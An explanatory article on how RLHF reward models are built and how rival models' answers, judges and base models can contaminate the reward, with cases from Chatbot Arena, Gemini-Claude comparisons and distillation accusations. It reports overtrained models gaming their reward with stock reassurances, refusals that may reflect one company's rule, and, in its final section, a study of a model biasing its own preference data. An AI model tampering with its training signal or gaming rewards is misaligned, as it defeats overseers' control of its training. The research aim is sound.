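# Reinforcement learning from chatbot comparisons and the contamination of reward signals by other models' outputs

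## How comparisons between chatbot answers become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers use RLHF mainly for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness, tone, or the right moment to refuse.

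In the textbook version, the developer's own chatbot writes both answers and people judge them. In practice, other companies' models often write the answers, judge them, or both, mostly because that is cheaper. The score can then favour the other model's phrasing, refusals or less visible traits, as well as the quality the developer wanted. This influence is called contamination, and how it enters depends on how the score is produced.

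### From two answers to a score

Before comparing answers, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to predict existing answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Comparisons come afterwards because, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, people and models can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can produce the better one.

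Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt. One answer recommends blotting and cold water, and the other recommends a hot wash, which sets the stain. A rater marks the cold-water answer as chosen and the hot-wash answer as rejected. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that a model can still learn from the comparison even if every answer to the prompt is wrong.

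OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described a pipeline that many later projects adapted. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked raters to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The raters, drawn from a team of about 40 contractors, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single label is noisy.

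To turn noisy labels into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the cold-water answer scores 2.0 and the hot-wash answer 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that 73% of raters will pick cold water. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Because the formula places all answers on a single scale, it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert notes that real preferences can be circular in this way.

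The reward model is a neural network that supplies the scores. Developers typically take an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and add one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, shows in a few lines of code. Training then adjusts the network to make this loss small, averaged over all preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss on the wine pair is 0.31. If the rater had picked the hot wash, the loss would be 1.31, and the push on the score difference would be 0.73 instead of 0.27. The reward model therefore changes most in response to pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

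The loss is calculated from the two texts and the rater's label, without the rater's reasons. If the cold-water answer also used a numbered list, giving numbered lists a higher score would lower the loss on this pair just as well as giving correct laundry advice a higher score. Only other pairs, in which an answer has one feature without the other, can correct that.

### From a score to a changed chatbot

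In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot (the trained model from here on) writes fresh answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. The older standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can go. Without a further restraint the trained model would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point:

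maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. π is the trained model, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the same model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and β sets its price. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

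π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The reward therefore only changes the probabilities of answers the reference model could already write, and an answer that model almost never gives needs a very high score to become common.

The division by β matters a great deal for contamination. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05 in its PPO experiments, and the table shows what the two formulas imply at that value.

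| Score difference between two answers | Predicted split of raters' votes | Change in the odds between the answers at the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 51.2% to 48.8% | × 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% to 47.5% | × 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% to 37.8% | × 22,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% to 26.9% | × 485 million |

A preference too slight to notice among noisy votes can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Actual training runs stop well short of the optimum, and developers may rescale the scores, so the last column shows the direction of pressure and isn't a forecast. But real runs still change the model a lot. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an early training run at Anthropic in which the trained model gave answers, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them.

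PPO needs an additional network, often as large as the trained model, to estimate how well the model would normally do on a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces that network with plain arithmetic. The trained model answers the same prompt several times (64 times in the original experiments), the reward model scores every attempt, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

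advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the last two less likely.

Now suppose that the four attempts are about equally good and score 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005. The advantages are exactly the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So when the attempts don't differ in what raters cared about, any remaining bias in the reward model produces as large an update as a real difference in quality would. The KL term, if the developers keep it, still discourages the model from drifting.

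Some papers omit the KL penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which covers mathematical reasoning with tools and takes its reward from a rule-based check against known answers. This kind of reward uses no preference pairs and no judge, so the contamination problem arises mainly in the open-ended part of a chatbot's training, where no program can check the answer.

### Two shortcuts around reinforcement learning

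Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The chatbot writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 candidate answers per prompt. Best-of-N sampling leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, and its effect is limited by how often the chatbot writes a given answer. With 16 candidates, an answer that the chatbot writes once in a thousand tries can be selected at most 16 times in a thousand. If developers then fine-tune the chatbot on the selected answers, a step known as rejection sampling, the reward model's scores do influence the weights.

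Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does away with the separate reward model. They run the optimum formula backwards. If the best possible model follows from the reward, then the reward must be recoverable from the model, as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains goes into the old loss:

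loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

DPO makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model, and it pushes harder on pairs that the trained model still ranks in the wrong order. The trained model also serves as its own reward model. Training is an ordinary fine-tuning run on a fixed file of preference pairs, which explains much of DPO's popularity with teams that lack the resources for PPO. The updates therefore act on the texts in that file, whoever wrote them, whereas PPO and GRPO act on new answers generated by the trained model itself.

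### When a model does the judging

Human labels are slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model acting as a judge. The developers showed the judge a conversation, two answers marked (A) and (B), and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. They used the probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. If the judge puts 80% on (A), training pushes the reward model to score (A) about 1.4 points higher than (B), the difference that corresponds to an 80% chance of (A) being preferred.

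The judge could also reason in writing before it answered, but then it tended to assign nearly all the probability to one response. The developers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. They trained the final reward model on 182,831 comparisons from the judge and 135,296 from people. The steps after labeling were the same as in ordinary RLHF.

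AI feedback can also work without a separate reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which an off-the-shelf language model directly scores the answers of the model being trained during reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell from outside how much today's leading chatbots rely on AI judges. Lambert writes in his chapter on preference data that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

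### Whose answers the pairs contain

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Preference pairs are on-policy if that model wrote the answers and off-policy if other models did. Strictly, on-policy means that the newest version of the model writes the answers at every step of training. The term is used more loosely for preference data, and Lambert counts answers from the current family of models as on-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which developers have the model write one batch of answers before training starts and then mix it with existing off-policy datasets.

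Models differ from one another more than their similar styles suggest. Dong and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of the same Google chatbot, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. On the same logarithmic scale, the Anthropic training run mentioned above moved its model by somewhat over 25. A reward model trained only on another model's answers may therefore have little relevant data for scoring the answers of the chatbot being trained.

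Training on a model's own answers (on-policy data) often works better than training on other models' answers, but not always. *CroCo* (2026) changed only which model wrote the answers in a DPO pipeline. EuroLLM-9B's own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings, while answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied only the source of the answers, using the same small preference model to label all the pairs. In a first round of DPO, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points on a chatbot benchmark from its own answers and 3.1 from other models' answers. Zephyr, an initially weaker model, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from others'. After that round of training on others' answers, Zephyr also did better with its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs variety in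 its training data early on and quality later.

Training on other models' answers may be the better choice for a weak starting model, and it is nearly always cheaper, so a developer who does it is not necessarily being careless.

### Where another model can enter

Another model can influence the reward by writing an answer, judging the answers, or serving as the base for the reward model.

When preference pairs include text from an outside model, or source model, the reward model can use any difference between that text and the other answer to predict which one is preferred. The original OpenAI pipeline largely avoided this because most of its comparisons were between answers from the lab's own supervised models.

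An outside judge's preferences enter the comparison data through its labels, not through any text of its own, so they can be present even when the trained model wrote both answers.

Developers most easily overlook contamination from a reward model's base, the language model it is built from, which has its own training history. Nothing foreign enters this way if the base is a copy of the model being trained, but many teams download a finished reward model or build one on another company's open model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version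 to variants of "Freedom". Malik and colleagues found a more practical problem, that PPO results fell markedly when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting points, even for reward models that topped the benchmark.

Contamination is any influence of another model on the reward that does not reflect what the developers or raters meant to reward. It occurs, for example, if the reward model learns to score a source model's usual opening phrase, but not if the source model's answers win because they are correct and the reward model learns to score correctness.

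A reward can also be faulty when no outside model is involved. *Constitutional AI* reports that overtrained models added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The lab's own models had written the answers and supplied the harmlessness labels. People outside a lab will often struggle to apply the definition, because few developers publish what they told their raters.

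Contamination also differs from distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on another model's answers. Distillation makes each successive token of those answers more likely, so the chatbot learns their wording directly. In PPO or GRPO, the trained model writes its own text and receives only a number as feedback. This reward is computed for every training prompt, including ones the source model never answered, and it can make a habit stronger than it was in the source model. If the source model's answers mostly lost their comparisons, the reward pushes the trained model away from that model's habits, which supervised training on its answers could not do.

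Off-policy DPO combines preference learning with copying, because it raises the probability of chosen texts that another model wrote. Dong and colleagues describe one well-known recipe of this type as an efficient form of distillation. When the model that wrote a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend copying directly by first fine-tuning on the chosen answers to obtain a reference model. If a chatbot trained this way picks up a source model's pet phrase, the phrase may have come from the copying, the preference step or both, so an experimenter has to test the fine-tuned reference model separately before blaming the reward.

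## Where the comparisons come from and whose answers they contain

A developer who wants preference pairs can take them from a public voting site, download an open dataset, or pay people to compare its chatbot with a rival's. In all three cases, the two answers usually come from different models. The sources differ in who picks the winner and whether the developer knows which model wrote each answer.

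### Public voting sites

The best-known source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a free website that researchers from three Californian universities opened in spring 2023 and that the company Arena (formerly LMArena) now runs. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how a visitor types any question and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. LMArena later counted over 3 million votes and more than 400 models.

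The site is meant to rank models, so it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model one score, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. Some match-ups are very lopsided. In the early data GPT-4 Turbo won 90% of its battles with Mistral 7B, so anyone who could recognise which model wrote an answer could have predicted most of those votes without judging the content. Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations that name a model or company, which removes the most obvious clue to authorship but leaves phrasing and layout as clues.

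Votes that people cast for a ranking can also go into training. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced by a newer version, a company could request the battles its model had taken part in so that it could improve the model. LMArena reserved the right to label the opponent "anonymous". Such data gives the company preference pairs in which one response comes from another model, often a competitor's. If the opponents are anonymous, the company can't easily check whether its reward model has come to favour a particular one.

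Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026. Arena gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, so if the data include both sides, the company receives a public model's answers along with those of its unreleased model. According to its *FAQ*, Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

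*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested whether training on such data improves models. With the training budget held fixed, fine-tuned models improved substantially when Arena data replaced some of the other examples. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. The experiment gives good reason to think that a lab would gain from training on Arena conversations, but it doesn't establish that any of these four companies has done so.

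### Open datasets

Outsiders can inspect preference data most easily when it is published in full. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected answers from many models and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used human judges. Two other widely used datasets are Nectar, also judged by GPT-4, and Skywork's preference data, which combines pairs from older datasets.

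| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena (January 2024) | 50 models, two per battle | About 90,000 visitors | 243,329 conversations |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 340,025 pairs |
| Nectar | At least five models, seven answers per prompt | GPT-4 | About 183,000 prompts |
| Skywork (80K version) | The models behind several older datasets, including HelpSteer2 | People and models | About 80,000 pairs |
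| HelpSteer2-Preference | Several models, two answers per prompt | Three to five people per pair, through the contractor Scale AI | 7,118 pairs |
| PRISM | 21 models (12 commercial, 9 open), up to four in the first turn | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 68,371 rated answers |

For each UltraFeedback prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four different models at random, so no pair contains two answers from the same model. They chose the pool of 17 models to make it less likely that a reward model would reward a style instead of quality. For example, the pool includes three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model, so its style appears in both better and worse answers. This helps less with OpenAI's style, because the company's two models in the pool, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were both among the strongest of 2023. However, Alpaca and Vicuna, also in the pool, had been fine-tuned on text from OpenAI's models,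 so something like OpenAI's style appears in weaker answers too. That fine-tuning also means the 17 models represent fewer than 17 independent ways of writing.

GPT-4 graded its own answers along with those of the other models. If the models were drawn evenly, it answered nearly a quarter of the prompts and wrote about 15,000 of the 255,864 answers. It scored all four answers to a prompt together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

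GPT-4's scores match human judgement better on some tests than on others. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone agreed with the human choice on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. OpenAI's raters, working on other data, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But Wang and colleagues cite later work in which a small reward model trained on UltraFeedback did little better than guessing on harder chat comparisons, apparently because the labels were noisy. GPT-4's labels may therefore be good enough to separate poor answers from decent ones but much less reliable when both answers are decent. In those close cases, a judge's other leanings can more easily decide the label.

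Wang and colleagues were far more selective. They asked raters to choose between two answers even when the difference was small, and to explain the choice in writing. They then discarded pairs on which the raters disagreed too much or had no overall preference. The 6,766 pairs in the training set were enough on their own to train a reward model that scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers. A version that started from a model trained on the raters' helpfulness scores reached 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time.

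Even in this carefully built dataset, which model wrote each answer may have affected raters' preferences. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour what they read last or that stronger models happened to write more of the second answers, but they don't settle on either explanation.

PRISM is valuable for studying contamination because, unusually, both answers came from the same model in roughly 19,000 of its exchanges. In the first turn of a conversation, up to four different models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Only the highest-rated model continued, giving two answers at every later turn. Kirk and colleagues found these answers more alike in style and content than answers from different models, with smaller gaps between the ratings. Recognising which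 model wrote the answers doesn't help a reward model rank such a pair, because a bonus for that model would raise both scores equally. Kirk and colleagues also told every model to stay within 50 words, so that raters wouldn't simply reward length.

### Gemini against Claude

Outsiders know about private comparisons mostly from leaks. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch obtained internal correspondence about contractors whom Google paid to rate its chatbot, Gemini. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic's Claude to improve Gemini AI* summarises the report. The contractors compared Gemini's answers with another model's on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness, and had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which was better. The other model was unnamed, but the contractors began to notice references to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in Google's rating platform. At least one answer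 explicitly identified the model as Claude, created by Anthropic.

One contractor wrote in an internal chat that Claude had the strictest safety settings. Claude refused one prompt to which Gemini had responded with nudity and bondage, and a contractor described Gemini's response as a serious violation. iPhone in Canada's *Google Leverages Anthropic's Claude to Enhance Gemini AI Performance* (2024) reports that Claude also declined prompts as unsafe, including requests to play a different AI assistant.

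If Google wants Gemini to avoid sexual content, a vote for Claude's refusal to produce it rewards behaviour Google intended. The refusal to play another assistant, however, looks more like one company's own rule. If raters voted for that refusal because the rest of the answer was polite and well written, a reward model could learn to favour the rule along with the good writing.

Google DeepMind spokesperson Shira McNamara said that the company compares outputs from different models as part of its evaluations, but denied that it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini. Google, a major investor in Anthropic, would not confirm whether it had Anthropic's permission for the tests. The Decoder described this kind of testing as common in the industry. The leaked correspondence, as these outlets report it, does not contradict McNamara's denial.

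### When an evaluation becomes training data

Comparing a chatbot with a rival produces a prompt, two answers and a verdict, which is all that a preference pair contains. The evaluation becomes training data once someone uses these records to train a reward model or run DPO. This requires no new answers or labels, and a different team could do it months later.

A test can also influence a chatbot in weaker ways. Developers may use the results only to choose between versions of their own model. Picking the best of eight versions by win rate passes on at most three bits of information from the comparisons, whereas the labels on 100,000 preference pairs can carry up to 100,000 bits, not counting any information in the texts themselves. Repeated choices pass on more, but the total grows slowly. Developers may also look at the prompts on which their model lost and commission new training examples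 for them. The rival's words then never enter the training data, but its strengths still affect what the data covers.

McNamara's statement rules out training on Claude's answers. It is less clear whether it also rules out choosing a Gemini version partly for how it performed against Claude, which many people would call evaluation rather than training.

Outsiders can't directly check whether Google trained Gemini on the contractors' verdicts, because a finished chatbot doesn't come with a list of its training data. If Gemini had become stricter in 2025, those verdicts could have been the cause, but Google could equally have rewritten its safety rules or hired raters who prefer caution. Outsiders would need either the training records or evidence that Gemini had picked up a habit so specific to Claude that the other explanations became implausible.

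### Claude as DeepSeek's grader

In Google's tests, people judged answers from the rival model, whereas Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Claude as the judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, some of these were rubric-based grading tasks that made Claude act as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

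A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about a company's accounts, it might give two points for the right profit figure, one for explaining the calculation and none for a guess. A judge given the question, an answer and the rubric can return a total, which an algorithm such as GRPO can use directly as the reward. The developer could also save the totals and train a separate reward model on them. Either way, the trained model would learn from Claude's judgments about what counts as a clear explanation or whether a half-right answer deserves a point.

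The figure of 150,000 covers all the exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, including reasoning tasks and requests to rewrite answers on politically sensitive subjects in a form acceptable to censors. Anthropic gives no separate number for grading. It traced the accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, but it didn't publish the logs. It could observe only the requests, so it had to infer from the prompts what DeepSeek did with the replies. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with DeepSeek and argues in the same announcement that its findings support restricting China's access to advanced chips.

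In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert expects the DeepSeek traffic to have had a negligible effect on whichever DeepSeek model the data went into. He writes that 150,000 samples barely amount to a substantial experiment in language model training. He suspects that a small team was trying out rubrics, and considers it extremely unlikely that Claude was grading answers live during a reinforcement learning run, because the access was spread over so many accounts.

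The arithmetic supports him on live grading. DeepSeek's original GRPO experiments scored 64 attempts at every prompt, and at that rate 150,000 gradings of one answer each would run out after about 2,300 prompts. Saved gradings could go further, because they can be used to train a reward model that then scores any number of answers. The reward model in Anthropic's own *Constitutional AI* was trained partly on roughly as many comparisons by a judge, and Wang and colleagues needed fewer than 7,000 pairs from people. If even a tenth of the DeepSeek exchanges were gradings, they could have been enough to train a usable reward model. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek did this. But even if there were too few exchanges to teach a model much about coding, there may have been enough to shape which answers a reward model scores highly.

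Anthropic attributed much more traffic to two other Chinese developers, with over 3.4 million exchanges from Moonshot AI and over 13 million from MiniMax, mostly for coding, tool use and similar skills. Lambert estimates that these totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. But he thinks copying answers is becoming less useful because large-scale reinforcement learning needs answers from the model being trained. That argument doesn't apply to grading, since a judge scores the trained model's own answers. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, they may use rivals' models less for writing answers and more for grading them.

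### The 2026 advisory and the replies

The US government made broader accusations in September 2026, when its signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

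The agencies list reinforcement learning among the capabilities that Moonshot AI and MiniMax extracted, next to supervised fine-tuning and software engineering. These short entries could mean that an American model supplied scores or that it supplied practice tasks. Anthropic had said in February that distillers sometimes want a model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A borrowed task with a checkable answer would contaminate the reward much less than a borrowed score, because it carries much less of the other model's preferences.

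The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period.

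The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation, so that the collected data is worth less. This could affect preference data, and a model trained on the altered responses could pick up habits that the source model doesn't show its ordinary users.

The Associated Press asked four of the six companies for comment (all but MiniMax and StepFun) and got no immediate reply, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, and the ministry urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique,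 and said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. This response defends distillation in general but does not establish what any of the six companies did.

The argument over Moonshot AI had begun by July, when researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claims about the company's Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The September advisory was more specific, alleging that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all agree that copying took place, but they are not fully independent sources, because the evidence of who sent which requests starts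 with the American companies.

### What the terms forbid and what developers disclose

Anthropic's commercial terms, as Techzine quotes them, prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, or to train competing models, without the company's approval. On a plain reading, this covers rivals that use Claude to grade answers as well as those that copy its text. It is less clear whether the terms cover side-by-side testing, which is routine even though a company that compares its chatbot with Claude is trying to build a better competitor. The terms make it easier to understand why Google insists that it uses such comparisons only for evaluation.

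Other providers also set such limits, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that their terms have long prohibited distillation for competitive purposes. Academics and builders of open models in the United States worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024, and he knows of no action against any of the smaller developers. His own team relied heavily on generated data for Olmo 3, an open model, and he considers any training on the output of a model one doesn't own arguably distillation.

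The terms probably discourage disclosure, because a commercial developer that publicly listed the models behind its preference data might be admitting to a breach of contract and would gain little. The most detailed accounts therefore come from people who release their data. Cui and colleagues name all 17 of UltraFeedback's source models and its judge. Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia name the contractor that supplied their raters and the Meta model they built their reward model on. Public information about Gemini comes from a leak and a spokesperson's denial.

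Some developers could not fully identify the models that contributed to their reward signal. A team that trains on battles against "anonymous" opponents doesn't know which models wrote the opposing answers. A team that downloads a reward model inherits the influence of the source models and judges behind every dataset used to train it, and would have to trace each dataset to identify them.

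## Why a vote for the better answer also rewards its author's habits

A preference label doesn't record why a rater chose an answer, so if an answer with a numbered list wins for its good advice, the reward model may learn to reward the list. The problem grows when one model's answers keep winning because they are more accurate. That model's habits, such as a common opening, frequent bullet points or a particular way of declining requests, then appear more often in the winning answers throughout the data, even if raters don't care about them or notice them.

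### A worked example

Suppose a developer compares an early version of its chatbot with a rival chatbot, which wins 70% of the comparisons because its answers are better. The rival chatbot also ends every answer with an offer of further help. The developer's chatbot never does this, and the raters ignore the offers.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 70% of the time corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The reward model can assign all 0.85 to the better content, all of it to the closing offer, or split it between them in any proportion. Every split predicts the labels equally well because the better content and the offer always appear together. The training method determines which split the model learns. Many methods include regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's internal weights small, and a common version penalises the sum of their squares. An equal split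 incurs half the penalty of putting the whole 0.85 on one feature, so the offer alone adds 0.42 to a response's score.

With that score of 0.42, the reward model predicts that raters would pick an answer with the offer over an otherwise equal answer 60% of the time, when they would split evenly. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. If β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of making the offer by exp(0.42/0.1), or nearly 70. A chatbot that made the offer in 10% of its answers before this stage would then make it in about 88%.

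These numbers are based on the assumptions that the reward model treats content and offer as two features of the same size, that training reaches the optimum, and that the developer doesn't rescale the scores. The least realistic assumption is that the rival's advantage in quality is the same in every pair. A real rival is much better on some prompts and worse on others, and the reward model can use that variation to learn how much weight to give quality. If it could measure quality perfectly, the offer wouldn't help it predict votes, and the offer's bonus would shrink towards zero as the data grew. But a reward model that can't check a fact or follow a proof misses part of the quality, and the offer can serve as a proxy for the missing part. The bonuses for habits are therefore likely to be largest in subjects where good answers are hard to recognise.

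Testing the reward model on more comparisons between the same two chatbots won't reveal the problem, because the offer and the better content go together there too. High test accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that scored as high as 99.5% on test comparisons but still led to the wrong behaviour, partly because they had picked up irrelevant features.

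### When losing answers have the habit too

The offer already appears in some losing answers, since the rival loses 30% of the time, but it would help much more if the developer's own answers contained it. If half of them did, both answers in those pairs would get the bonus and it would cancel out, yet the rival would still win 70% of the time. Only the content could explain that, so these pairs would push the content's share up towards the full 0.85 and the offer's share down towards zero. This correction again depends on whether the reward model can recognise better content.

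Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how often someone could guess the label from the habit alone, tossing a coin when both answers or neither have it:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |share of chosen answers with the habit − share of rejected answers with the habit|

In the original example, 70% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers end with the offer, so the guess is right 70% of the time. If half of the developer's own answers also end with it, the shares become 85% and 65%, and accuracy falls to 60%. If all of them do, accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

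An average over the whole dataset can hide differences between types of prompt. The rival might use more headings than the other model in maths answers and fewer in coding answers, so that the two gaps cancel overall. Curci and colleagues point out that the model being trained can still learn each shortcut separately, because its input includes the prompt. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises an analysis by Moya and colleagues, who found that DPO learns an irrelevant feature in two ways. If chosen and rejected answers differ in how often they have the feature, that difference affects training from the first step. Even without such a difference, the feature can gain weight because it is correlated with the content that raters care about. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports that the same analysis found less of this when the training data included ties, which give the model examples of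 visible differences that did not make raters prefer either answer.

### A model that biases its own training data

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report the most detailed experiment on this confound in *Alignment Tampering*. They studied a model that biases its own preference data, with the same model writing both answers in every pair and no rival involved. They deliberately built the link between quality and habit into that model, and they leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Most of the experiments are therefore about what happens once the link exists, although one comes close to the case of a rival's answers.

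Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on good and bad answers that they had an OpenAI model write. The habit they studied was using the word "AI", which appeared in nearly every sentence of the good answers. These answers were also accurate and safe, while the bad answers avoided the word and told users to do harmful things. The fine-tuned model learned to mix the two kinds when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", using "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to such prompts and 11.8% of its answers to others.

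Next, the model answered 5,120 prompts four times each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.21% of the pairs only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. By the formula above, someone who looked only for that word would correctly guess which answer was chosen about 70% of the time.

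To check that this imbalance wasn't specific to GPT-4.1, the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst answers to 1,000 prompts. Their choices showed much the same imbalance, with the word "AI" appearing only in the best answer in 36.05% of cases and only in the worst in 1.31%. When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, however, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its labels learned the opposite preference, choosing the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar comparisons.

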